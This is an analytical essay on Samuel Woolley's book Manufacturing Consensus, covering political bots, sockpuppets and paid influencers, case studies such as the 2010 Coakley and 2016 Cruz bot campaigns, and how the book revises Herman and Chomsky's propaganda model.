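# Samuel Woolley's book Manufacturing Consensus (2023)

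## The book and the interviews behind it

Samuel Woolley's *Manufacturing Consensus* (2023) is a study of the people who use automated accounts, fake identities and paid influencers to make political ideas look more popular than they are. Yale University Press published it on 31 January 2023 with the subtitle *Understanding Propaganda in the Era of Automation and Anonymity*. Woolley studied anthropology and cultural studies before starting a doctorate in communication under Philip Howard at the University of Washington in 2013. According to his *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he co-founded the Computational Propaganda Project at Oxford and directed its research until 2017, taught journalism at the University of Texas at Austin from 2019, and moved to a chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh in 2024.

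The title adapts that of *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's 1988 book on the American news media. Woolley uses "manufactured consensus" to mean a false appearance of wide support, created to win real support or attention. In the preface, quoted in Justin Hendrix's interview *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus* (2023), he calls the work "a book about people". In Frontline's *Sam Woolley*, a March 2018 interview for a PBS documentary, he said that computer scientists had studied fake grassroots campaigns online since about 2010, but social scientists had not. He said he wanted to talk to the people building the accounts.

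### The basic terms

Woolley and Howard coined the phrase "computational propaganda" for a research grant. It means the use of automation and algorithms on social media to manipulate public opinion. In *The evolution of computational propaganda* (2020), Woolley recalls an early case from the Arab Spring, when groups such as the Syrian Electronic Army used automated Twitter and Facebook profiles to inflate support for embattled regimes and drown out their opponents.

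A bot is software that does a task a person would otherwise have to do, and most bots have nothing to do with politics. A *political bot* is a social media account run by software that poses as a person for political ends. In April 2016 the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini published a list of nearly 500 Twitter accounts that he believed to be automated. Woolley and Guilbeault (2017) recount in *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* that many of these accounts posted an identical message, which urged people who had received automated phone calls from Ted Cruz's presidential campaign to report Cruz to the federal regulator. Ruffini also counted 400,000 messages about Donald Trump from the accounts in a month.

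A *sockpuppet* is a fake account that a person runs by hand under a false identity. *The Bots That Are Changing Politics* (2017), a Vice essay by Woolley and five other researchers, gives the example of China's "50 Cent Army", whose workers use many invented personas to praise the government or distract readers from a crisis. A *nano-influencer* is a real person with a small, specific following, roughly under 10,000, whom a campaign may pay to post. Woolley's American interviewees in 2020 talked about hiring teachers, religious leaders and small-business owners, often in swing states, because their neighbours already knew them.

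The line between a bot and a sockpuppet is less firm than the definitions suggest. In Democracy Paradox's 2023 podcast interview *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda*, Woolley said bot makers had told him that they log in to an automated account about once a month and write something themselves, which is enough to fool the platforms' detection software. His use of the word "sockpuppet" has also changed. In the 2017 paper, he and Guilbeault mention "sock-puppet accounts" as another name for armies of bots, but in the book he uses the word only for accounts with a human operator.

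### From one election to several regions

The book grew out of research on one American campaign, the 2016 presidential race. In a working paper released on 19 June 2017, Woolley and Guilbeault reported nine months of fieldwork on the race and a statistical analysis of tweets. Two ideas from the paper became central to the book. One was "manufacturing consensus", which at that stage referred specifically to an effect of bots. The other was the democratization of propaganda, Woolley's claim that nearly anyone can now run a propaganda campaign, which once took a state or a large firm. A version of the paper appeared as a book chapter, *United States* (2018).

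Woolley's doctoral dissertation, *Manufacturing Consensus: Computational Propaganda and the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2018), covered the same election. He carried out more than 40 interviews with experts from three groups: campaigns, journalists, and "digital constituents", meaning citizens who take part in politics online. He drew three concepts from the interviews, the first of which was manufacturing consensus. The second was the bot as an "information radiator", which journalists use to write simple stories, gather data and keep the public informed. The third was the bot as a proxy for its creator, related to the person who built it but separate from them. He still tells interviewers that there is always a person behind a bot.

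In 2020, Woolley's team in Texas conducted more than 80 interviews with data brokers, political consultants, digital marketers and party technicians, most of them in the United States and a few in Brazil, India and Mexico. The interviewees described a move away from crude automation and towards messages passed on by someone the audience trusts. The 2023 book therefore covers nano-influencers as well as bots and sockpuppets.

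The publisher says the book draws on eight years of international research. Hendrix writes that Woolley found interviewees in North America, Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, and the *South Asia Times* review mentions examples from Ecuador, Mexico, Russia, India and Turkey. The nine months and 40 interviews often associated with the project come from his dissertation and cover one country in one year.

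Park (2026) outlines the book's six chapters and conclusion in *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*. Woolley starts with the history that connects propaganda, social media and political bots, and develops the concept of manufactured consensus in chapter 2. He then discusses the users in turn: states in chapter 3, automated political influencers in chapter 4, commercial propaganda firms and the technology industry in chapter 5, and journalists in chapter 6. Kempf (2023), in *Digital Propaganda in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Woolley also shows reporters and activists using bots to spread better information. In the conclusion, Woolley proposes reforms and suggests that other researchers spend time among bots and build some, as well as interview the people who make them.

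### How Woolley did the research

Ethnography is research by long immersion among the people under study. Woolley likes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's name for it, "deep hanging out". The 2017 paper describes his fieldwork most concretely. During the 2016 primaries he knocked on doors for Bernie Sanders in Manhattan's Chinatown and made calls and sent texts for Hillary Clinton in Detroit. He went to Trump's campaign headquarters twice but got no further than the door. At a poorly attended meeting in a Chelsea technology shop, he heard Cambridge Analytica, then little known and later notorious for its work for Trump, explain its "behavioural analytics" for Ted Cruz. He also subscribed to every campaign's mailings and took screenshots of accounts that looked automated, since such accounts often vanish within weeks.

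Volunteering put Woolley near campaigns, but reaching the people who made bots was harder. He told Frontline that it took months to find the first one or two. After that, each contact led to others. Starting early helped, because before the scandals over Russian interference and Cambridge Analytica, bot makers thought of their work as clever and new and were glad to discuss it. Once the public had turned against them, Woolley needed other ways to find people to interview. He searched LinkedIn for people who had worked on particular campaigns, spoke to former employees of social media companies who regretted what they had helped to build, and interviewed people in prison for the kind of manipulation he was studying.

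Woolley told Hendrix that his interviewees talked to him for two reasons. Some believed in the cause, such as the "IT Yoddhas" (*yoddha* is Sanskrit for warrior), many of them volunteers who use racks of mobile phones to post in WhatsApp groups on behalf of the Bharatiya Janata Party, the party of India's prime minister Narendra Modi. Others had become rich and were proud of it. Woolley met a good deal of arrogance and bragging, and found that once people started talking, they would almost forget they were speaking to a researcher.

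Woolley also built some bots himself, working with collaborators over several years, and found it "really easy". Ethnographers call this participant observation, which means taking part in an activity to understand the people who do it. A person who cannot program can use If This Then That, a service that links apps so that one triggers another, and someone willing to learn a little can use the programming language Python. This is modest but direct support for his claim that propaganda no longer needs an institution behind it, at least as far as the tools go, though getting people to notice the bots is a separate problem.

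Woolley's research on the technology industry draws partly on his time as a research fellow at Jigsaw, Google's think-tank and technology incubator, in 2016 and 2017. According to Park, he uses that experience to describe companies that treat propaganda as a fault to be fixed with better code, even though their own advertising business helps sustain it. The fellowship gave him a view of the industry that few outside academics had. By his account, the platforms rarely answered his team's early approaches and never shared data with them. The fellowship also meant that a company within his field of study was funding him. The Vice essay discloses this funding and Jigsaw's payment of travel costs for the symposium behind the essay.

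### Four informants

The book opens with a man who goes by the pseudonym Hernan. Woolley said in Texas Public Radio's *Manufacturing consensus and the democratization of propaganda and disinformation* (2022) that Hernan considers himself a kind of "digital hype man". Hernan sells products too, but works mostly in politics, and Park describes him as a "growth hacker" who rents out the profiles of rising influencers to campaigns. He showed Woolley evidence that he had worked for politicians at a very high level in Mexico and South America, and that he had used paid influencers and bots to push content onto the front pages of YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. He also claimed millions of hits. Woolley takes these results as an answer to people who insist that no bot could fool them. That goes a little far, because a count of hits does not separate human visitors from automated ones, and Hernan's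 job is to produce impressive counts.

Carlos Merlo appears in the book under his own name, as the "King of Mexican Fake News", so other people have been able to check on him. Reporters visited his company, Victory Lab, shortly before Mexico's 2018 election for BuzzFeed News' *Meet The 29-Year-Old Trying To Become The King Of Mexican Fake News*, and he gave them a demonstration. His staff typed tweets into a spreadsheet, and a program posted them from fake accounts at a rhythm copied from other popular topics. Within two hours, a hashtag advertising the company was the fourth most tweeted in Mexico. He said he would charge a client about $10,000 to take a hashtag to first place, a tenth of what he said Twitter charged for a legitimate promotion.

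Merlo also said he controlled 4 million Twitter accounts and 4,000 Facebook pages made to look like local newspapers, and that he had 17 offices with 15 to 20 staff in each. The reporters saw one barely furnished apartment with about a dozen people in it, and could not verify how far his network reached. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) then examined the company's own publicity. Its *#ElectionWatch* reported that more than three thousand Asian accounts had liked a Spanish-language interview with Merlo, and concluded that Victory Lab had probably bought the likes. Merlo could produce a hashtag on demand, but he seems to have promoted his company with the same methods he sold to customers.

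Two more informants come from the 2017 paper. "Cassidy", a digital strategist who did contract work for the Trump campaign, explained the candidate's rise with agenda setting, the academic theory that the more often the media raise a subject, the more important the public thinks it is. According to Cassidy, Trump consciously reversed the usual order, setting the media's agenda himself by talking loudly and moving fast.

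"Jane" was working for the Republican National Committee when Woolley interviewed her in May 2016. She said campaigns commonly used social media bots, both in presidential races and "lower down the ladder", but she thought they were a waste of money. "Likes and retweets don't equal votes," she said. Several contractors shared her doubts, and some added that claims for psychological targeting were mostly exaggerated. Woolley and Guilbeault replied that bots might still affect voting indirectly, since they could change which information people came across. This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't address whether bots are worth the money, because an operation can change what circulates on Twitter and still be a poor use of a campaign's budget.

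### How far to trust the interviews

Jane is in some ways a better source than Hernan or Merlo. She had no service to sell, and she admitted to a practice that made her party look bad, while denying that it worked. But she is one person, and the paper relies heavily on her for the claim that Republican campaigns at every level regularly used bots.

Interviews like these are good evidence of methods and motives. A set of tweets alone could not show that bot makers log in by hand once a month, what a hashtag costs, or that the person behind an account regards running it as service to a party. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common any of this is. Woolley found his informants through introductions from other informants rather than by random sampling, and he disproportionately reached people who were proud of their work, regretted it or had been caught. His sample would miss discreet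 professionals who still have the job and see no reason to discuss it. Informants also cannot reliably report a campaign's effect, and the strategists in the 2017 study often did not know whether their bots had changed what anyone read.

The informants' anonymity is another difficulty. In a hostile Washington Examiner review, *A guide for Goliath on how to defeat David* (2023), Jack Baruth complains that informants with generic first names are "suspiciously eager" to confide in a man who despises them. Pseudonyms are ordinary practice in ethnography, and few people would describe deceptive work for politicians without one. But Baruth has a point about the eagerness, which Woolley does not really dispute. Woolley told Hendrix that all his sources had drawbacks and that part of the job was to "separate people's biases from what actually happened". He added that researchers have plenty of biases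 too, which he says he acknowledges in the book.

Campaign workers regularly contradicted one another, even within the same party, so for the 2017 paper Woolley checked their stories against news reports, documents and archived posts. Where a contradiction remained, he preferred to leave it in the text rather than decide who was right. This method works well when an event has left a public trace, as the anti-Cruz accounts did, but it helps much less with private dealings. One group told his Texas team in 2020 that it managed more than three million small-scale political influencers, or about one American in every hundred. Woolley reports the number as a claim, and because the payments were made outside the platforms, it would be very hard for anyone to verify it.

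## What manufactured consensus means and how it revises Herman and Chomsky

The phrase behind Woolley's title dates from 1922, when the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in *Public Opinion* about "the manufacture of consent", the shaping of public approval from above through mass media. Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations industry, published *Propaganda* in 1928. According to Park, writers of this period often regarded propaganda as elitist but necessary for a democracy to function. Woolley told Hendrix that he returned to these writers because people were discussing social media manipulation without any theory of it, and because the early work on newspapers and radio matched much of what he was seeing online.

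Sixty years after Lippmann, the phrase had become an accusation. Herman and Chomsky (1988), in *Manufacturing Consent*, asked how American news could serve the powerful when the press was private, competitive and free of formal censorship. Their answer was the propaganda model, in which five filters decide what the news media report:

1. Ownership: a large news outlet costs so much to start that only wealthy, profit-seeking owners can have one.
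2. Advertising: most of the income comes from advertisers, who want audiences with money to spend and avoid programmes that criticise business.
3. Sourcing: reporters depend on governments, companies and the experts they fund for a cheap, steady supply of stories.
4. Flak: complaints, lawsuits and boycotts punish outlets that offend people with power.
5. Anticommunism: fear of a common enemy makes it easy to discredit dissent.

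Herman and Chomsky compare Turkey and Poland in the early 1980s to show how the filters work together. Both governments were repressing trade unions, but Turkey was an American ally. A newspaper that took up the Turkish case would have had to pay for its own reporting, face flak from government and business, and perhaps upset its advertisers. Officials in Washington supplied the Polish story ready-made, and nobody powerful objected to it. None of this requires anyone to give an order, and the journalists often work with "complete integrity and goodwill".

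### From consent to consensus

In 2017, Woolley and Guilbeault used "manufactured consensus" to describe the use of bots to promote a candidate "who might otherwise be on the political fringes". By the time of the book, Woolley had extended the term to include false shows of support by sockpuppets and coordinated groups of real people, for ideas as well as candidates.

The change from "consent" to "consensus" matters because the two words describe different beliefs. Someone who consents to a policy has come to accept it, but a
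person fooled by a manufactured consensus is wrong about what other people think and may not yet have an opinion on the policy. The propagandist hopes that the opinion will follow. Faking agreement also takes much less control than winning consent from above, because it requires a supply of online accounts rather than a hold over the mass media.

Woolley told Democracy Paradox that he believes consensus is "much more powerful" than consent. He didn't say how to compare them, and his claim is not obviously right. Herman and Chomsky described a lasting bias in most of the national news, while a hashtag that someone paid to promote may stop trending the same day.

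The concept closest to manufactured consensus is astroturfing, which means disguising a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens. Astroturfing requires a hidden sponsor, but a lone enthusiast who runs a thousand accounts for a candidate also fakes the number of supporters. Manufactured consensus is therefore probably best understood as a broader term that covers most online astroturfing. Woolley uses the terms loosely, and calls some of the small groups that pioneered political bots "astroturfing groups".

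Disinformation is false content that someone spreads on purpose. A manufactured consensus misleads people about how many others support a message, which may be true or simply an opinion. The accounts that urged people to report Ted Cruz to the regulator would have been deceptive even if his campaign had broken the rules. The two often occur together, though. Woolley describes disinformation as "only the beginning", because real people then pass the content on in good faith.

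Manufactured consensus is less clearly distinct from agenda setting. Woolley and Guilbeault quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Manufactured consensus concerns what readers believe other people think. But Woolley also described it to Democracy Paradox as an illusion of agreement "that something is important", which is very close to agenda setting. The two are easier to distinguish if we treat fake popularity as one way of getting an issue onto the agenda.

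### Does visible popularity attract real support?

Woolley's case for taking all this seriously comes down to three steps:

1. People take visible popularity, such as likes, followers and trending topics, as a sign of real support, and are readier to back whatever seems to have it.
2. Automation and anonymity make this kind of popularity cheap to fake.
3. So a small group can make a fringe view look dominant and draw real followers to it.

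The second step is the easiest to accept. A bot builder asked Woolley to imagine one person running a thousand automated profiles that each tweet every minute. Together they would post about 1.4 million tweets a day. Woolley told Frauenfelder in *The Rise of Computational Propaganda* that a crude bot army costs very little on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. Better networks, in which each persona has matching profiles on several sites that people keep up to date, can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

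The first step is the bandwagon effect, the tendency to adopt a view because it seems popular. Woolley and Guilbeault wrote in 2017 only that fake support "theoretically" produces this effect. Woolley gave Frauenfelder the example of Gilad Lotan, a former colleague of Woolley's who bought a cheap Twitter following. Most of the bots eventually disappeared, but many humans had also followed Lotan, leaving him with a larger audience than before. Without a comparison account, nobody can tell how many of those people would have followed him anyway.

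A randomized experiment avoids this problem. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), changed the first rating on comments at a news-sharing website. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, on a Reddit-like site that the researchers could not name for legal reasons. The researchers randomly gave some comments a fake up-vote when they were posted, gave others a fake down-vote, and left the rest as a control group. Because the assignment was random, better writing could not explain a difference between the groups.

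ScienceBlog reports that a single fake up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to give a positive rating. The fake up-vote also raised the final rating by 25% on average, so the effect lasted as more people voted. Fake down-votes had no comparable effect. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they attracted further down-votes but also enough sympathetic up-votes to cancel them out. Both kinds of fake vote increased the total number of ratings, so some of the benefit of a fake up-vote may have come from drawing attention to a comment rather than from making readers think better of it.

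Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar test on Reddit posts. A random up-vote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and made a post 24.6% more likely to score 2,000 or more. Here a random down-vote did lower the final score, by 5.15%. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes a difference between Reddit and the earlier site that may explain this. Reddit ranks posts partly by score, so an extra vote also changes how many people see a post, while the site used in the 2013 experiment ordered comments only by time. That makes the 2013 experiment a cleaner test of how people respond to one another, though the Reddit results are a better guide to platforms where software promotes whatever looks popular.

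In another experiment, reported in *Curiosity Is Contagious*, participants saw questions with made-up vote counts, some high and some low. They rated the high-vote questions 2.39 points more popular than the low-vote ones, but were only 0.46 points more curious about the answers.

These results support a modest version of the first step, that faked approval draws some real approval, at least when approving takes one click. They do not establish the third step, because none of the experiments measured a political belief, and raising a comment's rating by 25% is much less than making a fringe view dominant. A real operation also fakes far more than one vote, which could make the effect larger or make people suspicious. Only field studies of actual campaigns can settle that.

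### A sixth filter

Herman and Chomsky revised their book in the early 2000s, just before social media became widespread, and Woolley told Hendrix that he wanted to continue the conversation from there. According to Park's review, he does so by adding a sixth filter to the propaganda model, the automated and anonymous manipulation of social media. Bots and sockpuppets make a story look more popular than it is, the platforms' algorithms promote it, and journalists may then report it. Manipulation therefore affects the supply of news before an editor chooses what to run.

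"Filter" is an odd name for this, because bots add material that would otherwise never have reached a newsroom. Herman and Chomsky wrote that their five filters "narrow the range of news". In the interview *Propaganda in the Free Press*, Herman explained that the media use a news item only if it passes through the filters.

There are two good replies on Woolley's behalf. The first is that adding material can also keep other material out, because front pages have limited space and readers have limited attention. Herman and Chomsky make this point themselves when they discuss sourcing. They describe powerful sources "inundating the media with stories", sometimes to push unwelcome news off the front page. They trace the tactic to the American government's propaganda committee in the First World War, which found that flooding news channels with official facts was one of the best ways to control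 them. Automated posts can similarly crowd out an opposition movement's posts on a hashtag it is using.

The other reply is that bots and sockpuppets also produce flak. Woolley told Hendrix that people in power in countries such as Turkey, Libya and Myanmar have used them to attack journalists and activists until some left the platform. This fits Herman and Chomsky's original definition, which allowed flak to come from a central organiser or from individuals acting alone.

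These replies show that social media manipulation can have a filtering effect, but they do so by treating it as a new version of the third and fourth filters. The case for a separate sixth one is weaker. The original model explains why news leans in a predictable direction, towards the interests of owners, advertisers and the state. A bot network leans whichever way its operator likes. The model also explains bias without a plot. As Monthly Review's *The Propaganda Model Revisited* puts it, the filters left journalists "largely oblivious" to the compromises they were making, whereas someone who builds a thousand fake accounts knows exactly what they are for. (The contrast is not complete, since Herman and Chomsky's organised flak groups were deliberate too.)

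Some writers on the left see no need for a new filter. ZNetwork's *How Social Media Supercharged the Propaganda System* treats fake traffic as a product of online advertising, where companies can pay for clicks and automate content, which would put it under the second filter. From the right, Jack Baruth argues in the Washington Examiner that most of the original filters are still at work. Woolley's addition makes more sense as a way around the filters, because it lets people without a newspaper, an advertising budget or a press office get material into the news.

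### Propaganda for everyone

Herman and Chomsky's first filter rests on the cost of starting a news outlet. They report that a profitable national weekly in Britain cost less than £1,000 to set up in 1837, while a new London daily cost an estimated £50,000 by 1867. Social media removed most of that cost. Woolley argues that this democratized propaganda, because the features that let anyone publish news or organise a protest also let anyone run a propaganda campaign. Twitter made this easier by tolerating automation and offering an open API (application programming interface), which lets outside software read and post messages.

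Woolley told Democracy Paradox that small groups are often the first to try a technique because no bureaucracy slows them down, and that governments copy them later. His example is a Tea Party group in Iowa that used automated accounts against Martha Coakley, the Democratic candidate in a 2010 Senate election in Massachusetts. Woolley acknowledges that parts of the Tea Party had very rich backers, so the group is an imperfect example of propaganda by ordinary people. In the 2017 paper, he and Guilbeault went further and wrote that bots built by citizens "probably" spread most of the propaganda and false information in the 2016 election. Their statistical analysis sorted accounts into bots and humans but did not show who owned the bots, so this claim remains a guess.

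Woolley uses the word "democratization" to provoke. In a passage from the book quoted in the Democracy Paradox interview, he writes that pairing democracy with propaganda may seem contradictory, "but it is deliberate". Kempf objects that amplifying some voices so that they count for more than others is "intrinsically antidemocratic". Woolley agrees. He told Texas Public Radio that he uses the word tongue in cheek and that this is "not really democratic action", because it often controls what other people can say. They therefore disagree only about the label. More people have access to the tools, but equality of voice, which matters more to democracy, has if anything got worse.

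Access has also spread unevenly. Money still buys more durable networks, and in the same radio interview Woolley described social media companies as "controlled by the powerful", a few moments before saying that almost anyone could spread manipulative content. Both can be true if many people can start a campaign but few can sustain a large one. He conceded more on Democracy Paradox in 2023, after Elon Musk had ended open access to Twitter's API. Woolley said that charging for access meant "a move back to a system where elites are prioritized", although other sites remained open. The democratization of propaganda is not a permanent feature of the internet if a company can reverse it by changing its prices.

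### When the aim is not agreement

Some campaigns aim to spread anger or apathy rather than get people to join a bandwagon. Woolley told Democracy Paradox that many operations do this so that people give up on politics or stop trusting institutions such as medicine and science. He compares this with the Soviet Union's "active measures", its covert political influence programme during the Cold War. Park likewise reports that, in the book, the goal is often apathy or "societal discontent", and that a flood of noise makes it hard for citizens to tell real public opinion from manufactured trends.

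This broadens the concept but also creates a tension within it. The bandwagon effect works only while people trust the numbers they see. Once they learn that likes and trends are easy to fake, a false majority should persuade fewer of them. That defeats a campaign meant to make a candidate look popular, but a campaign meant to make people distrust everything they read can succeed even after someone exposes its accounts.

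## How false popularity is produced

Woolley describes three connected levels at which people manufacture consensus. At the first, bots, sockpuppets and paid influencers inflate the likes, shares and followers of a person or an idea. At the second, the software that picks trending topics and recommendations counts this activity as interest and shows the content to more people. At the third, journalists report the trend, which makes it look legitimate. Their coverage sets off more posts and searches, which feed the first two levels again. According to Park, the book compares the process to an ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail.

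Woolley often illustrates the levels with the automated accounts that attacked Martha Coakley as anti-Catholic in the 2010 Massachusetts election. The case is unusually well documented because two computer scientists at Wellesley College, Panagiotis Takis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj, happened to be collecting every tweet that named Coakley or her Republican opponent, Scott Brown, in the week before the vote.

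### The accounts

In *The Fake News Spreading Plague*, Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017) restate the figures from their original study. On 15 January 2010, someone created nine Twitter accounts with names such as "CoakleyAgainstU" within 15 minutes. The accounts then sent 929 tweets to 573 people in 138 minutes. Every tweet linked to a website registered the same day. The site used out-of-context recordings of a speech by Coakley to claim falsely that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms.

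A new account has no followers, so ordinary tweets from these nine would have reached nobody. The operators instead sent replies to selected people, 96% of whom had tweeted about the election in the previous few hours. Of the 573 recipients, 143 retweeted the message. Mustafaraj and Metaxas estimate from the retweeters' followers that it could have reached 61,732 users. Twitter suspended all nine accounts as spam, but the retweets stayed up.

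Woolley, however, told Hendrix that Tea Party activists built "several hundred bot campaigns" and made it look as if hundreds of people were calling Coakley anti-Catholic. He may have confused the nine accounts with the hundreds of people they wrote to. The difference matters because nine accounts cannot look like a crowd. They wrote to people who were already arguing about the election, and those people made up most of whatever crowd appeared. It is also uncertain whether a Tea Party group in Iowa ran the accounts, as Woolley says. Mustafaraj and Metaxas call the accounts anonymous, while a PBS report quoted by Wellesley College attributes them to "a Republican group from Iowa".

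The 2016 botnet against Ted Cruz, a network of bots under common control, is closer to Woolley's description of a false crowd. Patrick Ruffini counted nearly 500 accounts that sent almost 2 million tweets in a month, or about 130 a day each. Woolley and Guilbeault report that most of the accounts had no followers. They describe the accounts as built for the purpose, but the content looks more like that of a general spam network hired for the job. Only about a fifth of the tweets concerned Trump, and the accounts also posted advertisements. One account mixed praise of Trump with Russian memes and offers of fake followers.

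### The algorithms

Woolley told Democracy Paradox that many bots are designed to create traffic that trending and recommendation algorithms will pick up, not to persuade anyone directly. If a platform ranks topics by the number of posts, a thousand automated posts can help move a topic onto its front page, where people will see it, even if no human reads the posts themselves. The anti-Cruz accounts retweeted Trump's social media director, Dan Scavino, nearly 15,000 times, which would have raised the retweet count on his posts even if the bots had no followers.

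In the Coakley case, the algorithm was Google's. In December 2009, a month before the election, Google began showing very recent tweets near the top of its search results. Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2010) argued in *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes* that this gave "disproportionate exposure" to lies and fabrications that would otherwise not have reached the first page. A candidate's supporters could keep a message recent by repeating it. The repetition would have annoyed their own followers, but it was aimed at the search engine and the people who used it.

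A screenshot that Mustafaraj and Metaxas published shows tweets attacking Coakley already in Google's results on 12 January, three days before the nine accounts existed. They also found in experiments that Google left out tweets from accounts that looked like spammers but included ordinary users' retweets of the same messages. So the 143 people who passed on the accusation showed it to their friends and could also get it past Google's filter.

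Woolley's YouTube example followed the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, when conspiracy theorists claimed that David Hogg, a student who had survived it, was a "crisis actor", a performer hired to play a victim. Woolley told Hendrix that bots and sockpuppets gathered around a hashtag making this claim, and that it then became the top trending hashtag on YouTube's homepage. He was probably speaking loosely, since YouTube's trending list ranked videos rather than hashtags. A video can also reach the top because real people watch it out of curiosity or anger. Since Woolley gave no figures for the fake accounts, the case illustrates the second level but is weak evidence for it.

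### The journalists

Woolley told Hendrix that his chapter on journalism draws more on Herman and Chomsky than any other part of the book does. The pressures he describes resemble their sourcing filter. Reporters have tight deadlines and compete for clicks, and social media gives them a free supply of quotations and statistics. Some quote a stranger's tweet as if it came from an interview, without checking that the account belongs to a real person. Others count posts to find out what the public cares about, and their counts include fake posts, though Woolley thinks some of this data journalism is excellent.

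Woolley uses the term information laundering for passing planted content through trusted people or news outlets so that it looks legitimate. Bot makers told him that this was their goal. The host of Democracy Paradox recalled an example from the book in which propagandists considered it an enormous win when a television journalist repeated their idea on national news. Woolley thinks some outlets are careless rather than deceived, and use a post because it suits the story, whether or not the account is real.

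The third level is the hardest to find in the Coakley case. Woolley says that newspapers and other media organisations picked up the accusation from the bots. Mustafaraj and Metaxas name one journalist who received one of the replies, John Carney, then at CNBC. Carney retweeted it without the link and added, "Wow! Political Tweetbots!" They also write that the attack would have gone unnoticed if they had not been collecting the tweets. Newspapers may well have covered what Coakley said about Catholics, since the recordings were genuine, but such coverage would not show that they got the story from the bots.

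The Daily Caller and the National Review reported Ruffini's discovery of the Cruz botnet and suggested that its accounts belonged to a larger network of fake Trump traffic, so their coverage wasn't laundering either. Woolley says several outlets reported the Parkland crisis-actor story because they were following social media trends, but he doesn't name them or say which repeated the claim and which debunked it. Debunking a rumour spreads it to people who hadn't heard it, but doesn't make it look legitimate.

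A study of a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 gives firmer evidence that planted stories can enter a wider conversation. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, present an interview with two of its authors, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University. The campaign invents a story, posts it online, and uses influencers to introduce it to communities that want to believe it. If this works, real users then spread the story themselves.

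The researchers followed 11 stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his family had supposedly bought. Each story came with a distinctive word, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had used with Zelenskyy's name before, so the researchers could measure the story's share of the conversation by counting posts that contained the word. In the week after a story appeared, it averaged about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X. The figure measures attention rather than belief, because it includes posts that mocked the story. Linvill thinks attention was the aim, since policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe.

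### Campaigns that use real people

Two of the methods Woolley describes need little automation. In the first, campaigns pay nano-influencers and give them scripts and hashtags. Woolley expects these influencers to have more psychological effect than a bot. Their posts can also affect the other two levels by making a subject look important to news organisations.

Paid influencers are difficult to regulate. A platform can delete a bot without silencing anyone, but a teacher who takes money to praise a candidate is still a citizen expressing an opinion. Woolley says influencers often disclose payments from companies, but American law is less clear about political payments. He also wonders what to do about people who post a campaign's material unpaid because it brings them likes. In such cases, a propaganda campaign is hard to distinguish from ordinary enthusiasm.

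Volunteers for India's ruling party, the BJP, use the other method on WhatsApp. The service is closed and encrypted and has no public list of trends, so a campaign has to reach people within their conversations. BJP volunteers join the groups themselves and post as members. To slow the spread of false stories, WhatsApp limited how often users could forward a message, but the party did not need forwarding to reach these groups.

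Woolley's interviewees said the limits on forwarding had helped the BJP. By their account, the party already had people in millions of groups, while a new rival could no longer use mass forwarding to catch up. This is plausible, and it would mean that a rule against manipulation protected the party best organised to carry it out. But the claim rests on the interviewees' account, and testing it would require comparing the parties' reach before and after the change, which encryption makes very difficult.

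Woolley's next book, *Encrypted Propaganda*, co-written with Trauthig, is about messaging apps. The University of Chicago Press will publish it in April 2027. It draws on about 180 interviews in fourteen countries with propagandists, activists and other users. Its premise is that political influence is moving from sites such as Facebook and YouTube to apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. People tend to trust what they read on these apps, even in large groups that include relative strangers. The book also covers activists who use the apps to avoid censorship and has a chapter on diaspora communities that resist propaganda.

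Woolley also worked on a shorter study of the subject, *Covert Campaigns* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. It drew on interviews with propagandists in 17 countries and a survey of more than 4,500 app users in nine. It recommended ways to reduce manipulation without weakening encryption, which people living under repressive governments need for their safety.

### Why platforms respond slowly

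Woolley's explanation starts with how fast the companies grew. Current and former employees told him they felt they were working on runaway trains, or building a plane while flying it. The companies had aimed to build things and see what happened, and by the time the consequences were obvious, they had billions of users and depended on advertising. Woolley and the communication scholar Mike Ananny, whom he quotes, both say we shouldn't feel sorry for companies that grew too large to moderate their own sites.

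Social media companies have financial reasons both to tolerate fake activity and to remove it. Fake activity makes their sites look busier, but bots also click on advertisements, and advertisers don't want to pay for those clicks. Woolley acknowledges that this undermines the companies' income. The companies have a weaker financial reason to act against real people who post for money.

Detection is also difficult because many accounts are only partly automated. Woolley adds that propagandists can buy old accounts once used by real people, which companies hesitate to delete because they might be suppressing genuine speech. Park reports that Woolley sees the companies as "treading water", reacting to each new tactic while leaving in place the anonymity that makes those tactics possible.

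This account underrates some of the platforms' changes. Google withdrew its original real-time feature, and when tweets returned to its results for a person's name, they came from that person's own account. Twitter stopped letting users edit the text of a tweet they were retweeting, and made retweets disappear when the original did. These changes closed the main routes the attack on Coakley had used, without anyone having to decide which accounts were bots.

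Human editors kept unreliable sources out of Facebook's Trending News feature until former staff complained in the press about bias against conservatives. According to Mustafaraj and Metaxas, Facebook replaced the editors with machine-learning software in August 2016, and fabricated stories were trending before the end of the month. Fake accounts also remain a problem. Warren and Linvill discussed X's removal of a network of 200,000 accounts.

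### What generative AI changes

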